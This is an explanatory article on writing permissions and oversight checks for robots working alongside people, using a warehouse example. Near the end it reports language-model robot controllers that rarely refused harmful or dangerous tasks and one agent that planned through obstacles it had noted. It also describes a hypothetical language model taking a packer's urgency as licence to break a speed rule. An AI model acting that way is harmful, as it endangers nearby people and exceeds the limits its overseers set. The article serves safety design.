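# Setting a machine's permissions and detecting when it needs human oversight in mixed-initiative teams

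## Permissions, abilities and duties in a team of people and machines

A mixed-initiative team is a group of people and machines working on a joint task in which more than one member may start, take over or end some of the actions. Such a team can be a warehouse crew and its mobile robots, a driverless vehicle and the staff who help it remotely, or a householder and a robot that tidies the same kitchen. Whoever sets up the team must decide what the machine may do on its own and when it must stop and call for a person. The everyday term "autonomy" is a poor guide to either decision because it doesn't distinguish between what a machine is able to do, what it may do and what it must do.

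Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm carries plastic totes from the shelves of a parcel warehouse to a packing bench, where a worker empties them. The robot finds a tote that has slid off its shelf and lies across an aisle. It is able to pick the tote up, since its camera can locate it, its gripper fits the handle, and its arm can lift twice the tote's weight. But the site manager allows only people to pick things up from the floor, so the robot leaves the tote where it is, messages the worker and backs out. The rule exists because some totes hold lithium batteries, which can catch fire some time after being knocked, and these totes look the same as the others from the outside.

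Lifting the tote is within the robot's *capability*, what it is able to do in the situation, but outside its *permission*, the stated rule about what it may do there. Sending the message is an *obligation*, a stated rule about what it must do. Engineers call a permission or obligation a *policy* once someone has written it so that software can check it, separately from the program that plans the work. The worker here is the *supervisor*, who receives the machine's messages and may give it limited orders.

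The split between capability and permission matches two senses of "autonomy" that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine can work without outside help, as a Roomba does when it vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars rover under the close command of NASA engineers has little self-directedness, however well it drives. Machines tend to gain the two at different times. In the article's brief history of uncrewed aircraft, engineers first worked on stable flight and following waypoints. Once the aircraft could do these things, operators had to decide what they were willing to let them do alone.

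### Ten actions and the sets they fall into

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition built the distinction into a scheme in their 2004 paper *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. In the descriptive half of the scheme, *potential* actions are all the actions by any team member that the software has a name for. *Possible* actions are the potential ones that someone could plausibly carry out in the present situation. *Performable* actions are the possible ones that a particular member has the skill and means to carry out at that moment, and some of these require two members to act together.

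The other half is about rules. *Permitted* actions are those the rules in force let a member take, and *obligated* actions are those the rules require of it. Two further sets come from crossing the halves:

- available = possible ∩ permitted
- achievable = available ∩ performable

Here are ten actions from the warehouse, sorted for the robot on that night.

| Action | Possible tonight? | Robot able? | Robot has permission? | Robot must? |
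|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a tote to the packing bench | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pick up the fallen tote | yes | yes | no | no |
| Report the fallen tote | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open the fire door | yes, the worker can | no | no | no |
| Carry a 40 kg drum | yes, the worker can with a hoist | no | yes | no |
| Carry a long carton with the worker | yes | only jointly | yes | no |
| Take a tote to the upper floor | no, the goods lift is broken | no | yes | no |
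| Look behind the end rack before turning in | yes, the worker can | no | yes | yes |
| Push an empty trolley aside | yes | yes | no | no |
| Restart after an emergency stop | yes | yes | no | no |

All ten actions are potential and nine are possible. The robot can perform five of them alone. It has permission for six, but only five of those are available because the lift is out of order. Only two actions, carrying a tote and reporting the fallen one, are achievable by the robot alone. Carrying the long carton is also achievable if the worker takes the other end. Someone who read only the robot's data sheet, or only the manager's rules, would badly misjudge what the robot will get done.

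The robot has permission to move the drum but isn't able to lift it. The manager wrote that the robot may carry any stock item, but its arm can lift only ten kilograms. A planning program that checks only the permissions will send the robot to the drum, where it will stall or, worse, tip the drum over. Checking the data sheet once isn't enough, because the robot's capability changes with the state of the battery, the floor and the gripper, while the written permission stays the same. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), which presents a robot system for shared handling work, describes a related problem with earlier methods of dividing tasks, which assume that the capabilities and availability of every person and robot are known beforehand.

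A machine can also have a duty it is unable to perform. This is probably the worse fault, because there is no visible failure. For example, the robot must look behind the end rack before it turns into the aisle, but its camera can't see there. It either never enters the aisle or breaks the rule every time it does. Meanwhile, the worker stops looking there because they know the robot is required to.

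The robot can move an empty trolley but isn't permitted to, because nobody thought of trolleys when setting the rules. At first this only causes waiting, but the later effects may be worse. A worker who has come over more than ten times in a night to move an empty trolley is likely to start approving requests without looking, or the manager will widen the rule to "anything in the way", which would also let the robot move the fallen tote. The manager deliberately withholds permission to move the tote or restart after an emergency stop, though the robot can do both. A table like this one doesn't show which gaps between permission and ability are deliberate, so someone has to record the reason next to each rule.

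The comparison also applies to the people. If the firm would hold the worker responsible for a collision, the worker needs permission to stop the robot and a stop button within reach.

### When is the initiative mixed?

Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with students. The term reached robotics in 1997, and researchers in both fields have disagreed about its meaning.

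Allen, Horvitz and colleagues had software assistants in mind when they wrote *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a group of essays from 1999. Allen defines mixed-initiative interaction there as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best. In the most general case, nobody fixes the roles in advance, and the parties negotiate them as they work. This is a fair description of a good partnership, but it is hard to apply as a test, because an inspector watching the warehouse would struggle to tell whether the worker and the robot were negotiating or just avoiding each other.

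In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, a mixed-initiative team must meet three conditions, each of which can be checked. The parties must have a joint task, more than one of them must be able to start, take over or end some of its actions, and more than one must have permission to do so. A basic robot vacuum cleaner fails these conditions. Once the owner presses a button, it cleans the floor and stops by itself. There is no joint task, because the owner does none of the cleaning while the machine runs. The owner can start a run or cut it short, but the machine can't start one, offer the owner a corner it can't reach or take that corner back afterwards. So a machine can be very self-sufficient without being part of a team. A model that started when it detected crumbs and asked the owner to lift a chair would come much closer to meeting the conditions.

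Jiang and Arkin use a stricter definition, in which an initiative is mixed only if each member has the authority to seize it from whoever holds it. They divide a mission into three elements, setting the goal, planning and execution, and count how many of these both sides may seize. If the count is zero, they call the system "disjoint", even if its builders called it mixed-initiative. Eight of the sixteen systems in their 2015 survey are disjoint. In one rescue system, the robot searched the camera images for victims while the operator drove, and neither could take over the other's job. In another, robots explored by themselves and the operator could redirect any of them, but no robot could overrule the operator. Of the other eight systems, seven shared one element, typically control of the robot's motion, and one shared all three.

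A machine's authority to take control from a person can be very narrow, though in most factories nobody would want it as a general arrangement. Jiang and Arkin count as an example a joystick that pushes back against the operator's hand when the robot senses an obstacle, so that the sum of the two forces steers the robot. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes the controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The report credits the system with saving several lives and adds that it may make pilots complacent. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, always keep ultimate authority with the human operator but let the machine avoid a collision without waiting for approval. They ask designers for protocols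 that specify when the person, the machine or both together have precedence in a decision.

Seizing control is then another action with conditions, and it belongs in the table with the others, as does changing the division of work. The National Academies distinguish *adaptive* automation, in which the system decides how much it will do, from *adaptable* automation, in which the operator decides. The review they cite found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and users' preference, though it drew on a small body of research. A busy operator may also be unable to give the decision enough attention.

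Jiang and Arkin's test seems too strict as a requirement for calling a team mixed-initiative. It would exclude many teams in which a robot may start tasks and ask for help but may never override a person, and those teams have much the same problems to solve. The test works better as a question to ask about any design described as mixed-initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) suggests that the question is still worth asking. It reports that earlier robot collaborators that used language let only one side lead the conversation, while those in which both sides could take the initiative did so only through physical actions. Its own system lets both the person and the robot take the initiative through language or physical action.

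### The ten-level scale and the quarrel over it

Long before the action sets, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described the division of authority in remotely operated underwater vehicles with a scale of levels of automation. The condensed version in common use has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

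Johnson and colleagues list six problems with the scale. The worst for anyone writing permissions is that people use a level to describe a whole machine, though it describes only one decision. The title of the original table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". The warehouse robot is at level 7 for carrying totes and level 1 for its own restart, and if the manager let it ask about fallen totes, it would handle those at level 5. A new worker who is told that this is a level 5 robot still doesn't know which objects it may touch.

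The levels also do not reliably run from less power to more. A computer that only offers options ranks low on the scale, but if it filters them first and the person cannot otherwise learn what was left out, the computer has already made much of the choice. A machine that does all the work, but only on a person's order, is fully autonomous in the sense of being self-sufficient but not at all autonomous in the sense of being self-directed. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

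Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their reply to a defence of the levels by the engineer David Kaber. They question whether the framework predicts human performance and deny that it offers useful input to the design of highly automated systems. The National Academies present the opposing view, held by Kaber and by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. They argue that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, can change from moment to moment, and have let researchers measure how automation affects people's workload and understanding of the situation. The National Academies committee concludes from that research that people are least prepared for a failure when the machine handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. Researchers probably could not have learned this without some way of grading automation, which supports using the levels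 as a research variable more than as a specification.

The best argument for a scale today is that it helps people talk to each other. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) takes an eight-level scale from NASA, gives the levels names such as "task delegation" and "goal delegation", and offers it as a common language for designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers. The researchers built a control interface for a fleet of uncrewed boats at each of those two levels and showed both to two naval experts. Neither level was best in every situation. They then showed a third design, which mixed the levels, to two more experts, who preferred different levels for different steps of a decision. The researchers concluded that authority should vary with the sensitivity of the action, so that the boats may carry out routine manoeuvres on their own but refer safety-critical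 actions to a person first. The evidence is limited to four experts and one type of boat, but it comes from people who set out to make levels work, and it lends some support to using a list of actions.

The same paper gives an example of how a level's name can conceal what the system is permitted to do. At the "task delegation" level, the human is "in the loop" and picks from tasks the system proposes. If the human picks nothing within a set time, the system goes ahead with its own proposal. The design lets the system take even safety-critical actions either with explicit approval or once a visible veto period runs out. A supervisor who knew only the level's name could easily be wrong about whether the system has permission to treat silence as consent.

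Some researchers no longer rank autonomy by level. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, treats autonomy as the set of algorithms an agent can perform. This definition covers only capability, but the set can be compared with a set of permissions. Johnson and colleagues would instead start from how people and machines depend on each other during the work. A level is a handy label for how one action is treated, but it can't replace a list of what the machine can do and what it is permitted to do.

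### Why state the limits, and what they miss

Even a clever robot may get its permissions wrong if it infers them from what it can do, what people seem to want and what nobody has objected to so far. In the example of the fallen tote, "Keep the aisles clear" is a plausible instruction, the robot can clear the aisle, and lifting the tote looks helpful, so the robot could wrongly conclude that it is allowed to lift it. Barnes and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which the machine's model of the world doesn't match the operator's and the machine misreads the intent behind a command.

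The case for explicit limits should rest more on what people need than on machines guessing badly, because better models will misread people less often. The manager's reason concerns batteries and may not appear anywhere in the robot's data. The worker has to predict what the robot will do next without reconstructing its inferences. After an accident, an investigator can read a rule and check whether the robot followed it, which is much harder to do with a guess about what people wanted. If the warehouse stops storing batteries, the manager can change one rule without changing anything else the robot has learned. However, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

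Explicit limits also have gaps. They cover only actions that someone has named. If "push a trolley" is missing from the vocabulary, the rules neither allow nor forbid it, and the outcome depends on whether the software permits unlisted actions by default. Many rules also depend on a measurement. A rule against moving the arm within two metres of a person does not protect someone the sensors have missed. Permitted actions can also combine badly. If the robot parks at one end of an aisle and a worker leaves a trolley at the other, they can trap a colleague in the aisle without either breaking a rule.

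In other cases, the rule applies exactly as written but no longer serves its purpose. People handle many of these by considering what the rule was for. Barnes and colleagues note that the army encourages soldiers to show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their orders. A robot with permission to carry totes may find one dripping on the shelf. Carrying it to the bench would not break any rule. Whether the robot stops depends on whether anyone has given it a way to detect the drip and a person to call.

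## Deciding what the machine may do and writing it down

Many gaps in a set of permissions arise before anyone has written a rule, because somebody forgot an action or never asked how it could hurt anyone. The warehouse manager can avoid most of them by first listing the actions that matter, then writing down the harm each can do, and only then choosing the limits.

### From actions to limits

The best place to list the robot's actions is the warehouse floor, where the manager can follow a robot for a shift and note everything it lifts, pushes, blocks or drives past. The list should include actions that nobody wants the robot to take, such as lifting a fallen tote, and actions that concern the team rather than the goods, such as restarting after a stop.

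The written permissions need to cover movements as well as jobs. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) describes a demonstration for NASA in which an astronaut on a simulated Mars excursion asked a robot to take a picture of him. The job failed because the robot was too far away and an earlier rule forbade it to move, although no rule mentioned pictures.

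Next to each action, the manager writes who could get hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. A robot carrying a tote can run over a foot or pin someone against a rack. A trolley it pushes can roll into a person around the corner. Lifting a fallen tote may start a fire an hour later at the packing bench. Sending a message does almost no harm, though people who get forty needless messages a night will learn to ignore the next one.

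The right kind of limit usually depends on the harm. A speed limit helps prevent the crushed foot, but the batteries need a limit on which objects the machine may handle. The manager can also restrict an action by place, time of day, force, how close people are, and who may order it. Machinery law and the site's risk assessment cap speed and force near people, so the manager only chooses values below those caps.

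Any limit the staff know also needs to be given to the machine. Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft followed a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the taxi speed limit, but nobody had given it to the aircraft.

### A permission sheet for the warehouse

The manager's first draft fits on one page. It covers the site's four robots, which may take only the actions it lists. The supervisor is whichever packer carries the handset that receives the robots' messages. All the figures are illustrative.

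| No. | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot may carry closed totes of up to 8 kg between the shelves and the packing benches, at up to 1.2 m/s, when the stock system or a packer orders it. | The arm can lift 10 kg, and open totes spill. |
| 2 | A robot must slow to 0.3 m/s within 3 m of a person and before it passes the end rack. | People need time to step aside, and the camera can't see behind the end rack. |
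| 3 | A robot must not pick anything up from the floor. | A dropped tote may hold damaged lithium batteries. |
| 4 | A robot must message the supervisor about any tote on the floor and back away to 3 m. | As for rule 3. |
| 5 | A robot must not enter a side aisle that a picker has closed. | The camera can miss someone kneeling at a bottom shelf. |
| 6 | A robot may push an empty trolley up to 2 m, with at most 50 N of force, if the supervisor approves that push. | Trolleys block the aisles several times a night. |
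| 7 | When the fire alarm sounds, a robot must leave the main aisle by the nearest side aisle. | The main aisle is the escape route. |
| 8 | A picker must close an aisle on the aisle's touch panel before kneeling in it, and reopen it on leaving. | Rule 5 doesn't work otherwise. |
| 9 | Anyone may stop a robot. Only the supervisor may restart it, standing within sight of it. | Whoever restarts it should see why it stopped. |

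Some of these rules repair faults in the old arrangement. The weight limit in rule 1 keeps the planning program from sending a robot to the 40 kg drum. The robot previously had to look behind the end rack, which it couldn't do, so rule 2 requires it to slow down instead. Rule 6 gives the robots a narrow permission to move trolleys, so that a tired supervisor doesn't have to improvise a broader one at night.

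### Turning the sheet into policies

People can read this sheet, but software can't check it yet. KAoS, a set of programs from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was an early attempt to close that gap for robots and other automated systems. Its user builds each policy as an English sentence from menus, and the software translates the sentence into a formal language. As Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, explain, the sentence names an actor, a type of constraint, an action and, where needed, some attributes of the action. There are four types of constraint, and a household vacuum cleaner is enough to illustrate them:

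- A positive authorisation allows an action. The vacuum cleaner may clean the kitchen and the hall between nine and five.
- A negative authorisation forbids an action. The vacuum cleaner may not enter the nursery.
- A positive obligation requires an action when some condition holds. If its brush jams, the vacuum cleaner must message the owner.
- A negative obligation waives a requirement. The vacuum cleaner need not message the owner about a jam between eleven at night and seven in the morning.

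"Need not" is easily confused with "may not". The waiver still allows the vacuum cleaner to send its message at two in the morning. An owner who doesn't want to be woken has to forbid night-time messages, and then decide whether to make an exception for smoke from the motor.

The actor in a policy can be one robot, a whole class of robots, or every robot except one. The rule "Robot X must beep before it moves" covers one machine and one sound. Johnson and colleagues prefer a rule that all robots must give a warning before moving, because it applies to a new robot as soon as it joins the team and lets a robot without a beeper flash its lights instead.

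Policies can also depend on what has already happened or on the state of the surroundings. One example from Uszok and colleagues bars anyone with two or more failed logins in the last five days. The manager could use the same kind of policy to stop a robot from trying to grip a tote again after three failed attempts in an hour.

In the NASA demonstration, the separate policies together produced something like teamwork. When the robot failed to take a picture, one obligation required it to tell the astronaut. Another required it to look for a machine that could do the job and to check with the astronaut before passing it on. The other robot then beeped and drove over. The robots had been programmed only to move, beep and take pictures, and the rest of their behavior came from the operator's policies. The scenario was staged, so it shows that the policies could work together but not how often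 they would in ordinary use.

### What happens to unlisted actions

No permission sheet covers every action, so the software needs a default. In KAoS, an administrator sets one for each group of actors. Uszok and colleagues call a group "tyrannical" if its actors may do only what is explicitly authorised, and "laissez-faire" if they may do anything that no rule forbids.

A forbid-by-default rule is the right one for any machine that can injure people. If the manager forgets to list an action under this rule, the robot stands still and somebody complains, whereas under an allow-by-default rule, nobody may notice the omission until the robot takes that action. An allow-by-default rule can also permit more over time without anyone deciding it should. When the maker sends a software update that teaches the robots to open doors, they are automatically permitted to open them, including the fire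 door.

The argument is weaker for a vacuum cleaner, which is light and slow and can do very few things. An owner who had to authorise each patch of carpet would give up, so "anywhere except the nursery" is a sensible rule.

Forbidding by default has drawbacks in the warehouse too. Robots wait, supervisors get annoyed, and the manager comes under pressure to write a broad permission. It can also be unclear what a permission implies. Rule 1 allows a robot to carry a tote to the bench, which surely includes driving there, but may not include nudging a trolley that blocks the only way through. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) propose a formal method for settling such questions. It takes a finite set of explicit permissions and the facts of the situation, and derives what an agent may do if it may act only with explicit or implied permission. A manager without such a tool can define "carry"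 on the back of the sheet as only lifting from a shelf, driving, and lowering onto a bench.

A default also applies only to actions that the software screens. In the robot system of Johnson and colleagues, the software screened only actions related to a current policy and let the others pass. The system was therefore laissez-faire about those other actions in practice, whatever the manager believed the default to be.

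### When two rules collide

*KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, an earlier paper by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists the contradictions the same software can detect. One policy may permit an action that another forbids, require an action that another makes optional, or require an action that another forbids. The warehouse sheet contains a conflict of the last kind. If the fire alarm sounds while a robot is in the main aisle and a picker has closed the nearest side aisle, rule 7 requires the robot to enter that side aisle and rule 5 forbids it.

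When two rules conflict, the system needs a way to choose between them. The early version of KAoS compared priority numbers and, if they were equal, chose the newer policy. The manager gave every rule the same number and added rule 7 last month after a fire inspection, so rule 7 would win and the robot would drive into an aisle where someone may be getting up off their knees. The other orderings available in the later version don't help much. It can also favour the narrower rule, but rule 5 is narrower in place and rule 7 is narrower in time. It can rank rules by who authorised them, but the same manager wrote both. It can let prohibitions override permissions, which is sound practice and settles the ordinary overlap between rules 1 and 5, but rule 7 is a duty, not a permission.

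So the manager has to choose, and puts rule 5 first. A robot that turns into a narrow aisle as someone runs out is worse than one in the escape route, which people can walk around.

Once one rule outranks another, KAoS can trim the weaker one by as little as possible. It treats each policy as a product of sets. If rule 7 covers the robots R₇, the places P₇ and the times T₇, and rule 5 covers R₅, P₅ and T₅, then three pieces of rule 7 survive:

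- (R₇ \ R₅) × P₇ × T₇
- (R₇ ∩ R₅) × (P₇ \ P₅) × T₇
- (R₇ ∩ R₅) × (P₇ ∩ P₅) × (T₇ \ T₅)

The backslash means "leaving out". The first piece is empty because both rules apply to every robot, as is the last because rule 5 applies whether or not there is an alarm. The middle piece covers every robot, in the side aisles that nobody has closed, during an alarm. This means a robot must leave the main aisle by the nearest *open* side aisle.

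The two rules no longer contradict each other, but they still aren't good enough. On a busy night the nearest open aisle may be 60 m away, and the robot would drive that far among people trying to get out. The algorithm can't detect this problem because it checks only whether the rules are consistent. The manager therefore adds to rule 7 that the robot must park against the left-hand wall if no side aisle is open within 10 m.

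A general principle that emergencies override everything would be the wrong way to settle such cases. In a transport security project that Johnson and colleagues describe, a fire inside a closed area lifted the ban on entering so that robots able to help could go in. But the warehouse robots can't help with a fire, and an alarm makes it more likely that people are moving about in the closed aisles.

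### Expiry and changes

Temporary permissions tend to become permanent because nobody remembers to withdraw them. The manager therefore sets rules 1 and 6 to expire on 31 March, after which the robots may not carry totes or push trolleys until someone reviews the rules. Letting the rules expire is safe because the robots may do only what the sheet permits.

An end date on a prohibition has the opposite effect. If a picker's closure of aisle 6 expired at midnight, rule 1 would let the robots back in even if the picker was still there. Closures should therefore last until a person ends them. At the end of each shift, the supervisor takes ten minutes to walk the aisles and reopen any that people forgot to reopen. When a temporary rule ends, the older rules should return to their original form. KAoS does this by keeping a link from each trimmed policy to the original.

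Changing a rule is also an action, so someone must be responsible for it. KAoS treats approving a policy as an action that policies can themselves permit or require. In the warehouse, the supervisor may tighten a rule for one shift, but only the site manager may loosen one, because a mistaken restriction usually just wastes time, while a mistaken permission can lead to someone losing a hand. Restrictions can still create hazards. If a supervisor closes five aisles as a precaution, all four robots will go down the sixth.

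Software can also switch between sets of rules that people wrote in advance. In the transport security project, a program adjusted what the robots were authorised to do as the US government's threat level moved from green to yellow to red. This saves time, but the input that triggers the switch then needs as much care as the rules.

No robot may edit the sheet. If a rule keeps stopping a robot, the robot can report how often this happens, and the manager can consider the count when deciding whether to change the rule.

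### Rules that bind people

Rule 5 protects a kneeling picker only if the picker has obeyed rule 8. Software can't make a person touch a panel the way it can block a robot's action, so a rule for people is a weaker protection than it seems. The manager should assume that pickers will sometimes forget, and check that the result is still tolerable under the remaining rules. Here the remaining protection is rule 2, which slows the robot near anyone its sensors detect. That protection is weak because the camera can miss a kneeling person, which is why rule 5 exists. The manager might do better to install a light barrier across the aisle to close it automatically.

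People's orders also need rules. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) criticize most earlier work for assuming that the machine would accept whatever the operator entered, although operators are fallible. They sort conflicts by who or what disrupts the plan and whose plan suffers, considering the operator, the machine, the outside world and the procedures. An operator can give two contradictory orders, order something physically impossible, or break a procedure, deliberately or not. The operator and the autopilot can also steer the same aircraft in different directions.

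The warehouse's sheet only needs to say that no packer's order overrides a rule. If a packer orders a robot into a closed aisle, the robot declines and displays the rule's number, so the packer knows whom to talk to. Without the number, the packer will probably press the button again.

### Approval, veto or report afterwards

A permission can come with different amounts of supervision. The robot may have to wait for approval before it acts, it may announce the action and go ahead unless someone vetoes it in time, or it may act and report afterwards. These are levels 5, 6 and 7 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, applied to one action at a time. Researchers who study the supervision of several vehicles call waiting for approval "management by consent" and going ahead unless vetoed "management by exception".

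Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent and veto for people supervising up to four simulated aircraft, and varied the quality of the automated advice. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent had significant advantages over manual control and gave the best performance and situation awareness. The results for veto were mixed. A later study by the same group found no difference, so the evidence for consent is weaker than the first experiment alone suggests.

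Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with twelve people, most of them students or military personnel. After at least ninety minutes of training, each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The software offered four levels of help. The first was a table of times and targets, and the second was a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. At the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself when preset conditions were met, and the operator had up to thirty seconds to veto each step.

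Operators with the veto arrangement did best on several measures but also had more of the worst outcomes, in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias in this group, meaning a tendency to go along with the machine without checking. Operators at the grade with suggestions instead became fixated on perfecting the schedule. Twelve people is a small sample for four grades of automation, but the pattern under veto is what one would expect when doing nothing counts as agreement. The errors are worrying because they affected decisions that nobody could reverse.

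A veto also doesn't free the supervisor from having to keep up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* models how many aircraft one person can handle when the time vehicles spend waiting for attention is included. Including it cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was the operator losing track of what was going on. The number still fell by 36% under a veto arrangement, which ought to remove most of the queueing, so a plan that assumed ten vehicles per person would have to be reduced to about six.

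Approval takes time, because a careful supervisor checks before agreeing. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force experiments in which people took longer to finish a routing task when the level of automation was high, because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. In another experiment, participants assigned new imaging tasks to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft, with high or low automation for each step. They were faster when both steps had a similar level. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced evidence that people given mixed levels lost track of which one was in force.

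This complicates setting authority action by action, which van Tuijn and colleagues recommend for uncrewed boats. A reasonable compromise is to let the arrangement differ between jobs but keep it the same for all steps of one job. For example, if a supervisor has to approve pushing a trolley, the robot shouldn't treat silence as consent to the detour that follows.

The choice for each action depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how often it happens, and whether a person will be watching. The robot carries totes hundreds of times a night and a misplaced tote is easy to fetch back, so rule 1 requires only a record afterwards. It pushes trolleys less often and could hurt someone out of the camera's sight, so rule 6 requires approval. A separate rule has to cover what the robot does if nobody answers.

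The sheet has no veto rules because a supervisor who is packing boxes and glances at the handset every five minutes would catch only about one in ten thirty-second veto windows. An audible alert would raise that share but interrupt the supervisor for every action. A veto suits work where someone is already watching and where the action would be acceptable even if that person looked away. It is a poor substitute for approval when the only reason for using it is that the supervisor is too busy to approve actions.

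### Maps, formal rules, plays and plain language

Most people find it easiest to state a limit by drawing it on a map. Owners of many robot vacuums use a phone app to mark off a room or draw a box around the dog's bowl on the floor plan the machine has made. Professional systems use the same idea. In a US Navy project that Johnson and colleagues describe, one person managed four robots searching for a clear landing lane. During the demonstration, the team declared part of the ground off limits, and the returning robots drove around it without any change to their own programs.

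A zone specifies only a location, though. It can't include conditions such as "not while someone is kneeling there" or "not with a heavy tote", and it protects the wrong spot if somebody moves the rack or the dog's bowl. The warehouse uses zones for rule 5 and the site boundary, and states the rest in words.

Formal rules like those in KAoS can express much more, and software can check them for contradictions. Mercier and colleagues object that the operator must write many of them and that they may conflict. This objection is strong for a mission in unknown terrain but weaker for a warehouse with nine rules, where the harder part is agreeing on which sensor readings count as "closed" or "person nearby".

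To avoid giving every instruction separately, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed borrowing the idea of a *play* from team sports, where a coach calls a short name and each player knows what to do. The team defines a procedure beforehand, and the supervisor then calls it and fills in a few details. "Clear aisle 6" could mean that robots in the aisle finish their current lift and leave, the others plan around it, and the panel shows the picker when the aisle is empty. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) reports work by NASA and its partners on this form of delegation for crews who share several uncrewed aircraft.

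Plays save attention because one call replaces several approvals. For the same reason, they can hide a step that the supervisor would have refused, so calling a play should never widen the permissions. If "clear aisle 6" involves moving a trolley, rule 6 still applies, and the robot has to ask. Plays also don't cover events that nobody rehearsed, so the team still needs a permission sheet.

When a language model runs a robot, designers can also write the rules in ordinary sentences and give them to the model along with the task. Google DeepMind did this in AutoRT (2024), a system in which language models choose tasks for a group of robots. Its "robot constitution" set permissions by instructing the model to avoid tasks that involve people, animals or sharp objects. It also included a limit on capability, which was that the robot had only one arm.

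Rules in plain language can cover objects that nobody thought to list. "Don't carry anything that is leaking" would stop the robot from carrying the dripping tote that the other rules miss, provided that the camera detects the drip. The manager can also include the reason for a rule, which may help the model with unusual cases. But the model interprets the rule and the task together, and may infer from the task a permission that the manager never gave. If a packer tells a robot to get the last totes to the bench before the lorry leaves, the model could take the hurry as permission to pass the end rack at full speed, although rule 2 forbids it.

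The manager can't check such an interpretation in advance, so plain-language rules are most useful for narrowing what a robot does within its permissions. For example, the model may refuse a tote that rule 1 allows if the tote seems to be leaking, but it may not pick one up from the floor just because the packer seemed to want it to. A language model can also help write the rules by translating the manager's sentence into a formal policy and then back into a sentence. The manager can compare the two sentences and catch a change in meaning before the robot uses the policy.

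## Checking each action against the permissions

A rule on the manager's sheet has no effect until the software checks the robot's next action against it. Suppose a packer types "bring tote 114 to bench 2" into the handset. A planning program, which on newer robots is often a language model, turns the order into steps: drive to rack 6, lift the tote, drive to bench 2, lower the tote. A second program turns each step into a path across the floor, and a third turns the path into wheel speeds, perhaps fifty times a second. The software can check the rules at any of these stages, and the choice of stage determines which violations it can detect.

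| Where the check sits | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan, before the robot moves | A route through an aisle that a picker has closed | A picker who closes the aisle a minute later |
| On each action, just before it starts | A newly closed aisle, or a push without the supervisor's approval | A person who steps out during the action |
| On the motion, many times a second | Driving at 1.2 m/s within 3 m of a person | Whether the tote came off a shelf or off the floor |

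Replanning after a rejected plan takes a few seconds, while a robot that stops halfway down an aisle blocks other traffic. But the information used to check the plan is old by the time the robot reaches the aisle. The warehouse therefore needs to check rule 5, on closed aisles, once on the plan and again at the mouth of the aisle.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for robot arms run by general-purpose AI models. A "task gate" reviews the order together with the current camera images, and an "action gate" reviews each action before it runs. Within a long action, a "commit gate" reviews operations such as pouring or opening the gripper. The planner has no standing permission to move anything. Each gate grants permission only for the task, action or operation it has just reviewed.

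None of this helps if some commands can bypass the checks. If a maintenance tablet can set the wheel speeds directly, the sheet doesn't restrict whoever is using it.

### Why the checker is a separate program

Giving the planner the rules in its instructions, as Zhu and colleagues do, is worthwhile because it will then propose fewer actions that the checker has to reject. Relying on the instructions alone would be simpler, but the evidence is against it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when they received them as text requests, but only 25% when they were writing programs for a simulated robot and 18–19% when they were directly setting the position of its gripper or joints. The survey also cites an agent that reasoned explicitly about the obstacles in front of it and then made plans that ignored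 them.

Results on real hardware support the same conclusion. The robotics group Robocurve gave three AI models control of two-armed robots and asked them to do five deliberately dangerous tasks. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that the models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

A separate checker would still be worth having if planners became much more reliable. It can be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and it can stay the same when the planner changes, so the manager doesn't have to start again with every software update. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes a similar point about robots with learned controllers, where the monitor intervenes before an unsafe action regardless of how the maker trained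 the controller.

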